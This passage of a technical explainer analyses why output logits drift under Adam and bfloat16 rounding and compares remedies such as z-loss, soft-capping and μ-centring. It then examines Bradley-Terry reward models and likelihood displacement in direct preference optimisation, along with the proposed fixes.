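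To test this account, they trained GPT-2-style models using Adam, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, or Coupled Adam for the embeddings. Coupled Adam averages the squared gradients over the vocabulary, so all tokens have the same denominator. In models with 125 million parameters (weights) trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of μ reached 2.14 with Adam, 0.11 with Coupled Adam and 0.01 with SGD. The test losses were 3.03, 2.97 and 3.00 respectively.

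Unequal denominators thus explain most of the drift in these models, but some remains at larger scale. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, μ reached a length of 0.49 with Coupled Adam, against 0.96 with Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but did not test, that the remaining drift comes from weight tying, which uses the same vectors for the input and output embeddings, because gradients from the input side need not sum to zero.

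The shift can become very large. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, measured the average logit in two families of published models on Wikipedia text. Kim then subtracted the average output embedding and remeasured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss.

| Model | Size of the shift (99th percentile) | Perplexity with the shift | Perplexity without it |
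|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 263.9 | 42.58 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 273.9 | 29.56 | 29.56 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5 | 25.43 | 25.43 |
| Pythia-160M | 756.7 | 41.68 | 41.68 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.8 | 24.81 | 24.81 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.7 | 17.42 | 17.42 |

### A rounding example in bfloat16

In exact arithmetic, the shift would also have no effect on the gradients. The gradient that reaches the hidden state is the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)eᵢ over the vocabulary. Subtracting μ from every eᵢ leaves this sum unchanged because the differences pᵢ − yᵢ add up to zero.

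Computers round numbers, however, and most large models do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight bits of precision. Between 2^k and 2^(k+1), neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2^(k−7) apart, so the spacing is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and 0.5 between 64 and 128.

The logits (0.7, 0.3, 0) give probabilities of 0.461, 0.309 and 0.229. Adding 100 to each gives (100.7, 100.3, 100), but the nearest representable numbers are 100.5, 100.5 and 100. The probabilities become 0.384, 0.384 and 0.233, so the first token is no longer more likely than the second. With a shift of 1,000, representable numbers are 4 apart, so all three logits round to 1,000 and each token gets a probability of one third. Softmax implementations usually subtract the largest logit before exponentiating, but this can't restore differences already lost to rounding.

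### Precision and delayed failures

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) studies training runs that look healthy for a long time and then deteriorate permanently. The researchers trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered efficient for that size. Only the precision of the output layer varied. "Mixed" bfloat16 stores the weights in 32 bits and rounds them for each computation, while "true" bfloat16 also stores the output layer's weights and optimiser averages in 16 bits. The table gives the number of failed runs out of five at each peak learning rate.

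| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | not run | not run | not run | not run | 0 |
| Mixed bfloat16 | not run | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| True bfloat16 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, which stayed stable, so growth alone was not enough to cause a failure at this scale and training length. In the bfloat16 runs, the gap between the computed logits and a 32-bit recomputation grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The failures in true bfloat16 may have a further cause, since that setting also rounds the weights after every update. The runs used higher learning rates than normal, which is a common way to reproduce large-model instabilities in small models, and Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not fully transfer.

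Rounding can also stop the gradient itself from summing to zero across the logits. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard code computes the correct token's gradient as its probability minus 1. When the model is confident enough, that probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient becomes zero, while the other tokens' small gradients stay positive. This happens even in 32-bit arithmetic for the logits (9, −9, −9). Because the gradients then have a positive sum, even plain gradient descent would lower the average logit.

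Barron and colleagues rearrange the formula so that it never adds the small term to 1. On a modular arithmetic task, a network with the standard loss fell from 61% to 23% test accuracy when it reached the rounding threshold, but with the corrected loss it kept improving, reaching 85%. Their softmax needs a further change for use inside attention layers because, according to *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), it produces undefined gradients when a mask leaves only one option.

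Chen and colleagues tried the corrected loss in their own setting at a learning rate of 0.1. All five runs in true bfloat16 still failed, but later. In mixed bfloat16, none failed within the 16 billion tokens, though the logits and their rounding error kept growing. So in mixed precision, rounding the logits was not enough by itself to cause a failure in that time, and the lost gradients probably contributed.

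### Penalties, caps and centring

**Z-loss** adds the penalty λ(log Z)² to the cross-entropy, where Z is the softmax denominator and λ is usually 0.0001. Most accounts credit it to PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, but Kim also cites Mesh TensorFlow, a 2018 system for training large models. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) give the same probabilities, but log Z rises from 2.41 to 102.41 and the penalty from 0.0006 to 1.05. Logits of zᵢ = log pᵢ make the penalty zero for any set of probabilities, so a sufficiently flexible network could minimise both losses at once.

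Z-loss, λ(log Z)², does change the probabilities as it moves Z toward 1. Its gradient with respect to logit i is 2λ(log Z)pᵢ, which at (102, 101, 100) with λ = 10⁻⁴ is (0.0136, 0.0050, 0.0018). A gradient step therefore lowers the largest logit most and narrows the differences between logits, which cross-entropy constrains. The penalty also constrains high logits more than low ones. A single logit can fall without limit and barely change the penalty, as long as the others keep Z near 1.

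*Baichuan 2: Open Large-scale Language Models* introduced **max-z loss**, which penalises the square of the largest logit. At (102, 101, 100), its gradient acts only on the 102, so it too narrows the differences between logits. The penalty can still be zero for any set of probabilities, because subtracting the largest logit from all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Here that gives (0, −1, −2).

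**Logit soft-capping**, used in Google's Gemma 2, replaces each logit z with c·tanh(z/c), usually with c = 30. Small logits hardly change, so (2, 1, 0) becomes (1.997, 1.000, 0). But if 100 is first added to each logit, (102, 101, 100) becomes about (29.93, 29.93, 29.92), and the probabilities become almost equal. The shift is no longer free, because cross-entropy now depends on it. The cap stays in the model after training and, with c = 30, keeps the difference between any two logits below 60.

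**Output-embedding centring** subtracts the mean output embedding, μ, from every output embedding after each update. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) call this μ-centring in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*. It turns the logits (102, 101, 100) into (1, 0, −1) and, in exact arithmetic, leaves every probability and cross-entropy gradient unchanged. With tied weights this no longer strictly holds, because the subtraction also changes the input embeddings.

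The same paper also proposes μ-loss, a penalty of λ‖μ‖². Its gradient is the same for every token, so under plain gradient descent the penalty moves only the part that all tokens share. Adam can rescale this gradient differently for each token, so the penalty can also change the differences between tokens.

Changing the optimiser can prevent the drift. Chen and colleagues use SGD with momentum for the output layer and AdamW for the rest. In *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, Lau and Su (2026) subtract the vocabulary average from each update both before and after rescaling it, because rescaling each token separately can make the average nonzero again. In a model similar to Gemma 3 1B, this reduced the final growth of the logits compared with AdamW. Neither method changes the loss, but both change how the model learns the differences between logits.

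| Remedy | Effect on the differences between logits |
|---|---|
| μ-centring, untied embeddings | None in exact arithmetic |
| μ-loss | None directly, but possible through Adam |
| Z-loss | Narrows them, mostly by lowering likely tokens |
| Max-z loss | Narrows them by lowering the top token |
| Soft-capping | Compresses and bounds them |
| SGD or projected updates | Same loss, but a different path of learning |
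| 32-bit output layer | None beyond smaller rounding errors, and the shift remains |

### The 2026 comparisons

Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 16 to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They measured learning-rate sensitivity, the average amount by which the final loss exceeds the loss at the best rate, with the loss of diverged runs capped at its starting value. For the largest untied models, sensitivity was 0.412 with no remedy, 0.253 with weight decay, 0.109 with z-loss, 0.073 with soft-capping, 0.061 with μ-centring and 0.056 with μ-loss. They treat the last three as equally good because divergence is partly random. A stronger z-loss, with λ = 0.1, reduced sensitivity only to 0.101.

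Chen and colleagues report final losses for models with 162 and 404 million parameters. These models had no learnable scale factors in their normalisation layers, which makes them prone to spikes. An asterisk marks runs that spiked and did not recover.

| Method | 162M, rate 0.1 | 162M, rate 0.175 | 162M, rate 0.3 | 404M, rate 0.1 | 404M, rate 0.175 | 404M, rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
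| AdamW | 3.642 | 3.733 | 10.845* | 3.295 | 11.125* | 28.241* |
| Z-loss | 3.636 | 3.718 | 7.495* | 3.161 | 3.249 | 6.588* |
| μ-centring | 3.637 | 3.701 | 5.950* | 3.172 | 3.231 | 7.115* |
| SGD, momentum 0.99 | 3.683 | 3.649 | 3.736 | 3.186 | 3.173 | 3.167 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, z-loss and μ-centring give almost the same loss, and SGD is slightly worse. At 0.3, only SGD remains stable. Setting its momentum to 0.9 gave higher losses at every rate. The ranking of z-loss and μ-centring is less clear than in the study by Stollenwerk and colleagues. At a rate of 0.21, the 404-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.289 with z-loss but failed with μ-centring, with a loss of 5.144.

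Centring sets the average output embedding to zero after every step, so drift in that average cannot have made the centred runs fail. Chen and colleagues also tested subtracting each token's average across the hidden dimensions from its update, which does not restore the cancellation over the vocabulary. This kept the smaller model stable at every learning rate, though not the larger one. Both results indicate that training at these rates has sources of instability other than the free shift.

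Z-loss can also disturb training when it has a large shift to remove. Kim continued training GPT-2 with a variant of z-loss at ten times the usual strength, and the 99th percentile of the gradient's length rose from 5.6 to 47.8. When Kim centred the output embeddings and applied the same penalty, the 99th percentile was 5.7.

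## Training on comparisons: reward models and direct preference optimisation

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one themselves. Developers of language models therefore collect comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. A reward model is a network that learns from these choices to assign a score r(x, y) to answer y given prompt x, scoring the whole answer rather than each step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

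The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

For example, scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88. The formula is a softmax over two options, so adding the same constant to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, as it does with a language model's logits. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.

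### One free constant for each linked group

If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the scores leaves the loss unchanged, because

(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + f(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Every prompt therefore has its own free constant. It has several if its answers fall into groups that no chain of comparisons links. To see why, suppose two sets of scores, r and r′, give the same probability for every compared pair. Because σ is strictly increasing, they also give the same differences, so

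r′(y₁) − r(y₁) = r′(y₂) − r(y₂)

whenever an annotator compared y₁ with y₂. The change from r to r′ is the same at both ends of every comparison, and so along any chain of comparisons. Answers in different groups never appear in the same comparison, so each group can shift by its own amount.

For example, suppose A, B, C and D are answers to one prompt, and annotators compared A with B and C with D. The scores (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −4, −5) have the same loss, but C ties with A for best answer under the first set and is worse than B under the second. Adding a comparison between B and C would leave only one free constant.

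Real datasets resemble this example. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that N answers often come with only N/2 comparisons, because each answer appears in one pair. That leaves N/2 free constants. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between language models' answers. Its 130 models were in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each.

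A reward model still gives every answer a definite score, because one network computes all the scores from features of the text. Suppose the score is w₁u + w₂v, where u is the length of the prompt and v measures the accuracy of the answer. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, w₁u cancels, so w₁ receives no gradient and keeps its initial value. Comparisons from all prompts train w₂, and the answers A, B, C and D become comparable through v, although no annotator linked them.

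Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks. If the true reward is smooth enough, the differences between fitted scores converge to the true differences as the number of comparisons grows. The guarantee covers pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs, so if the two responses in a training pair always answer the same prompt, it does not cover differences between responses to different prompts.

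### Which uses of the scores survive

Adding f(x) doesn't change the ranking of answers to one prompt. It also doesn't change which of two language models has the higher average score on the same set of prompts, since both averages shift equally.

The result of RLHF survives too, at least in theory. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. RLHF maximises

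the average of r(x, y) under π, minus β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers. This follows because the objective equals β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π\*), which is largest when π = π\*. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, e^(f(x)/β). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore treat rewards that differ only by an f(x) as equivalent.

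If no comparisons link two groups of answers to the same prompt, shifting one group's scores relative to the other's can change both the ranking of the answers and the optimal policy. Suppose comparisons link A with B and C with D, but don't link the two pairs. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 25% and β = 1, the scores (1, 0, 1, 0) lead to probabilities of 37%, 13%, 37% and 13%. The scores (1, 0, −4, −5) fit the comparisons equally well but lead to 73%, 27%, 0.5% and 0.2%.

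Adding f(x) to the rewards can change which answers pass a threshold and how answers to different prompts compare. Suppose a developer keeps only answers with a reward above 0, and two answers to a prompt have rewards of 2 and 1. Both pass. Subtracting 1.5 from both rewards leaves one passing answer, and subtracting 3 leaves none, yet the loss is the same in all three cases. Rafailov and colleagues note that some earlier work shifts the rewards so that their average is zero for every prompt. This convention removes the ambiguity without adding information. A prompt with only excellent answers gets the same average as a prompt with only terrible ones.

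Sun and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts, which would link the groups. Such pairs should also be easier to judge, since answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In their model of annotators, the share of correct labels rises from 67% to 84% when the variance in quality grows tenfold. The proposal depends on quality having a common scale across prompts, so that an annotator can sensibly rank a recipe against a piece of code.

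### Annotators who attend unevenly

Linking all the answers removes the extra constants but does not guarantee correct scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers annotators who notice some differences more easily than others. Xing models the log-odds of a choice with probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), as η + bΔ, where Δ is the true difference in quality, b is the attention the pair receives, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the answer shown first. If b is the same for every pair and η is zero, the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, with all scores multiplied by b.

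When attention varies, an exact fit exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C have true qualities 2, 1 and 0, and the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C, and 2 for B over C. Around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no exact fit exists.

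Annotators then prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts B above A. When annotators compare every pair equally often, the fit ranks answers by total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times and A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times.

This fit is unique up to one constant, so the wrong ranking does not come from a free direction, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct it. A richer model that includes attention has no such unique fit, because log-odds of 0.4 are consistent with Δ = 0.4 and b = 1, but also with Δ = 4 and b = 0.1. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate quality, attention and default tendencies. For example, an even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good or that annotators missed a large difference.

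Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The votes combine many prompts and voters, which can also produce cycles, so the result does not show that uneven attention caused them. The misfit was also small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison.

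### How the normalising term cancels in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the free constant in four steps.

1. Solving the formula for π\* for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, which is intractable. But β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it has the form f(x).
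3. The Bradley-Terry probability contains only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels.
4. Replacing π\* with the model in training, π, gives a loss that needs only the probabilities of the two answers.

The resulting loss for one comparison is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]).

The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref). Adding the same nonzero constant to the implicit reward of every answer to a prompt is impossible, because the answers' probabilities must sum to one. So if the comparisons fixed the difference in implicit reward between every pair of possible answers, only one π would fit.

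### A lower loss with both answers less likely

In practice, a prompt may have only one comparison. The probabilities of its n possible answers must sum to one, and the loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two compared answers, so n − 2 directions remain free. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers log-probabilities of −10 and −12.

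| Log-probabilities (preferred, rejected) | Difference | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| (−10, −12) | 2 | 0.693 |
| (−10, −14) | 4 | 0.598 |
| (−30, −34) | 4 | 0.598 |

The last two rows have equal loss. The last row has a lower loss than the first, even though the preferred answer is about 485 million times less likely. The rejected answer's probability falls by an even larger factor. The lost probability goes to answers that do not appear in the loss.

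Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, distinguish three ways the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities can grow. Both can rise, with the preferred one rising faster; both can fall, with the preferred one falling more slowly; or the rejected one can fall while the preferred one holds steady or rises, which is what developers usually want.

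### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss also falls. They call the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement and a question about whether the model agreed with it, and the answers were one token long. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

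| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
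| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

The variants differ only in capitals or a leading space, so those gains are harmless. But when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often became more likely.

Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens in safety training. They used DPO solely to teach refusal to two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two answers to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to other answers, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and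 from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

Later measurements found that the probabilities of answers fall in ordinary preference training too. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the average log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers also fell on test data. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) examined 500 programming examples and found that DPO raised the model's confidence in its own most likely output and lowered it in every other type of answer the researchers tracked.

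Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how DPO changed the log-probabilities that Pythia-410M, a small language model, assigned to answers on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic. On average, log-probability fell by 11.90 for preferred answers, 26.35 for rejected answers and 27.55 for unrelated answers, while it rose by 5.85 for the most likely output.

### Similar answers pull each other down

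The DPO loss allows the probabilities of both answers to fall but does not require it. One reason training lowers both is that the two answers share weights. Suppose DPO changes only the final hidden state h, and each answer is one token whose logit is the inner product of h with the token's output embedding. A gradient step then moves h along the preferred token's embedding minus the rejected token's.

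In this example, the embeddings are Yes = (2, 0), No = (−2, 1) and Never = (−3, 0), where the first coordinate roughly represents agreement. No is preferred to Never in the training comparison, so training moves h from (−1, 3) in the direction No − Never = (1, 1).

| Hidden state h | Probability of No | Probability of Never | Probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3) | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 |
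| (0, 4) | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| (1, 5) | 0.730 | 0.002 | 0.269 |
| (2, 6) | 0.119 | 0.00004 | 0.881 |

The loss falls in every row. "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes".

For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. They add up the hidden states along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They computed this score for a standard preference dataset and trained models on subsets of 512 comparisons with different scores. The higher the scores, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell. With the lowest scores, it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the falls. The theory assumes that training can adjust each hidden state independently,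 which real networks do not allow, but higher scores still went with larger falls in all the models they tested.

Chen and colleagues state the condition for any network. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. In gradient flow on one comparison, DPO changes the log-probability of the preferred answer at a rate proportional to

‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l.

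The preferred answer loses probability if s_w·s_l is larger than ‖s_w‖². For example, if s_w = (1, 1) and s_l = (2, 1), the rate of change is 2 − 3 = −1 for the preferred answer and 3 − 5 = −2 for the rejected answer, so both log-probabilities fall and the difference between them grows.

### The squeezing effect

A second explanation is the squeezing effect, in which training that pushes down an already unlikely answer shifts probability to the most likely one. Suppose four options have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step of size 1 on the logits lowers the log-probability of the last. The last logit falls by 0.99, and each of the others rises by its own probability. The new probabilities are 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. The most likely option gains 0.10, mostly from the second and third options, which the step did not target.

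*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this effect to explain why preferred answers lose probability late in DPO training. By then the rejected answers are very unlikely, which makes the effect stronger. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle images and text, similarly attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model would hardly ever give.

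Squeezing alone cannot explain the single-token results. If training acted directly on the logits, the upward push on the preferred token and the downward push on the rejected one would cancel for all other tokens, and the preferred token would gain probability. In longer answers, the pushes no longer cancel after the first word that differs, because the rejected answer then has contexts of its own, where only the downward push acts. Shared layers can then carry the effect of that push to other contexts.

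*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) bases a different prediction on the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's, π/π_ref. If the desired change spreads this ratio over many answers, training should flatten the distribution, and the preferred answers lose probability to many others. Squeezing instead concentrates probability on the most likely output, as Mouiche and Bahi measured in Pythia-410M. Won and colleagues found that flattening changes went with better instruction following, and more concentrated changes with better answers to knowledge questions. A fall in the probability of the preferred answers is therefore not always a sign of damage.

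### What DPO leaves out of its regulariser

In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) argue that the problem, which they call likelihood underdetermination, comes from the loss itself. They start by rearranging the DPO loss.

Let d be the difference between the implicit rewards of two answers, and let p be the probability that annotators prefer the first. The expected loss for this pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). Since log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = d, this equals

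−(p − ½)d + KL(½‖σ(d)) + log 2,

where KL(½‖σ(d)) compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability σ(d).

The term −(p − ½)d lowers the loss when d favours the answer that annotators prefer. Averaged over pairs, it becomes a sum of single answers' log-probabilities, each with a weight that depends on how often that answer wins. The KL term is a regulariser that is zero only when d = 0, meaning that training has changed both answers' probabilities by the same factor relative to the reference model. It does not depend on which answer annotators preferred, so it could also be applied to pairs that no annotator has seen.

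If the regulariser covers all pairs of possible answers, it is zero only when every answer's probability has changed by the same factor. Since probabilities sum to one, that factor must be 1, so π = π_ref. Standard DPO, however, evaluates the regulariser only on the sampled pairs. In the example with β = 0.1, the log-probabilities of both answers can therefore fall by 20 without changing the regulariser. The full regulariser also pairs each of these answers with unsampled answers whose log-probabilities have hardly changed. For each such pair, d is −2 and the regulariser rises from 0 to 0.43.

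Guo and colleagues prove that with the full regulariser, any optimal solution has the following properties:

- All unsampled answers, and sampled answers with no net preference, have the same ratio π/π_ref = C.
- Answers that annotators prefer on balance have a ratio above C.
- Answers that they reject on balance have a ratio below C.

C is close to 1 as long as the sampled answers hold only a small share of the total probability, both before and after training. A large fall in probability shared by all the sampled answers is then no longer optimal. The result requires the regulariser to give every possible answer some weight. It also requires an optimal solution to exist, which the loss does not always guarantee.

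A sum over all pairs of answers is as intractable as Z(x). The paper's method, PRO, treats all unsampled answers as one combined answer. If the sampled answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the combined answer has probability 0.6, so the method needs no further samples. In experiments, PRO reduced the fall in likelihood and performed at least as well as DPO.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, reach a related conclusion from the original RLHF problem. They show that the DPO loss derived from that problem also follows from one whose penalty covers only the sampled answers. For each sampled answer, the penalty is proportional to π log(π/π_ref), which is lowest when π is π_ref/e, about 37% of the reference probability. If some unsampled answer has at least as high a reward as the sampled ones, every optimum of this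 second problem cuts each sampled answer to that level or below.

### The fall to expect after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a model on the preferred answers before DPO, and *From r to Q∗* (2024) argues that DPO should then make those answers less likely. For answers drawn from the reference model, the average of log(π/π_ref) is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative unless the two models are identical. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and training changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, with an average of −0.22. Fine-tuning makes the reference model produce answers similar to the preferred ones, so the average log-probability of the preferred answers should also fall whenever DPO changes the model. In the paper's experiments without prior fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the average for preferred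 answers stayed above zero.

We can predict the direction of the change from this argument, but not its size or where the probability goes. The paper warns that DPO may move probability from all the answers in the training data to answers outside it. Razin and colleagues found similar falls in single-token experiments on base models that had not been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning is not a necessary cause.

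### Fixes and what they add to the loss

We can use the example above to test a proposed loss by checking whether the loss falls or rises when the log-probabilities drop from (−10, −12), where the model equals the reference, to (−30, −34). In the table, a and b are the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of the preferred and rejected answers. They start at (0, 0) and end at (−20, −22), with β = 0.1 for the losses that use it.

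| Method | Loss for one comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(a − b)) | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| IPO, target 5 | (5 − (a − b))² | 25 | 9 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.95 | −log σ(β(a − 0.95b)) | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| DPO-Shift, factor 0.5 | −log σ(β(a − 0.5b)) | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| SquaredPO | −log σ(β(a·e^(−a) − b·e^(−b))) | 0.69 | About 0 |
| Gate-DPO, ten-token answers | −log σ(β(a − gb)) | 0.69 | 2.06 |
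| DPO with a fine-tuning term, weight 0.1 | DPO loss − 0.1·log π(y_w) | 1.69 | 3.60 |
| DIL-BCE | −log σ(a) − log σ(−b) | 1.39 | 20.00 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as a − b grows, but IPO's loss reaches its minimum when a − b hits a finite target, so training then stops pushing the difference higher. IPO's loss still depends only on a − b, so adding the same amount to a and b leaves it unchanged.

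DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor below 1. This changes the free direction but doesn't remove it. With a factor of 0.5, the loss stays the same if the rejected log-ratio falls by 2 whenever the preferred one falls by 1. Yang and colleagues prove that, when the two answers have similar gradients, a smaller factor helps the preferred answer more but typically reduces the difference between the answers. They recommend a factor close to 1. In the earlier example, where both log-ratios fall, the loss still decreases with any factor above 0.91.

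SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, changes the penalty so that it is lowest at π = π_ref instead of at 37% of π_ref. This removes the fall in probability built into the sampled-answers problem, and displacement was milder in their experiments. But putting the minimum at π_ref is necessary, not sufficient, to prevent displacement, and the joint fall in the example still lowers this loss almost to zero.

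Gate-DPO also multiplies the rejected log-ratio, but by a number g that depends on how likely the rejected answer currently is. With Mouiche and Bahi's settings for whole answers, g is 0.99 when the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities is 0.2, and 0.02 when it is 0.02. So the downward push nearly stops once the rejected answer is very unlikely. *MaPPO* (2025) softens the same push using prior knowledge about the answers.

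Adding a fine-tuning term, the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the preferred answer, makes the total loss depend on that answer's absolute probability. However, the model then also learns to imitate the preferred answer, whatever its quality. DIL-BCE has a separate term for each answer, so shifting all the answers' scores by the same amount changes the loss. PRO instead penalises differences between the sampled answers and all other answers.

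Two remedies leave the loss unchanged. In one, Chen and colleagues change the relative weights of the gradients for the preferred answer, s_w, and the rejected answer, s_l, during training. When s_w·s_l is positive, the preferred answer's probability rises and the rejected one's falls only if, for each comparison, the weight on s_w divided by the weight on s_l lies between s_w·s_l/‖s_w‖² and ‖s_l‖²/(s_w·s_l). For s_w = (1, 1) and s_l = (2, 1), this range is 1.5 to 1.67, so a ratio of 1.6 meets the condition, while DPO's ratio of 1 does not.

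Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This removed most pairs of two refusals, and DPO on the remaining comparisons raised refusal rates. Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss on the full data also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the fine-tuned model.

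| Method | Difference between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extended fine-tuning | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same difference between preferred and rejected answers, but the preferred answers lost probability under IPO and gained it under Gate-DPO. The fall under IPO was small, even though its loss does not constrain shifts common to both answers. This suggests that much of the damage under DPO comes from continuing to push the answers apart after they are already well separated.

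## Rewards known only as a total

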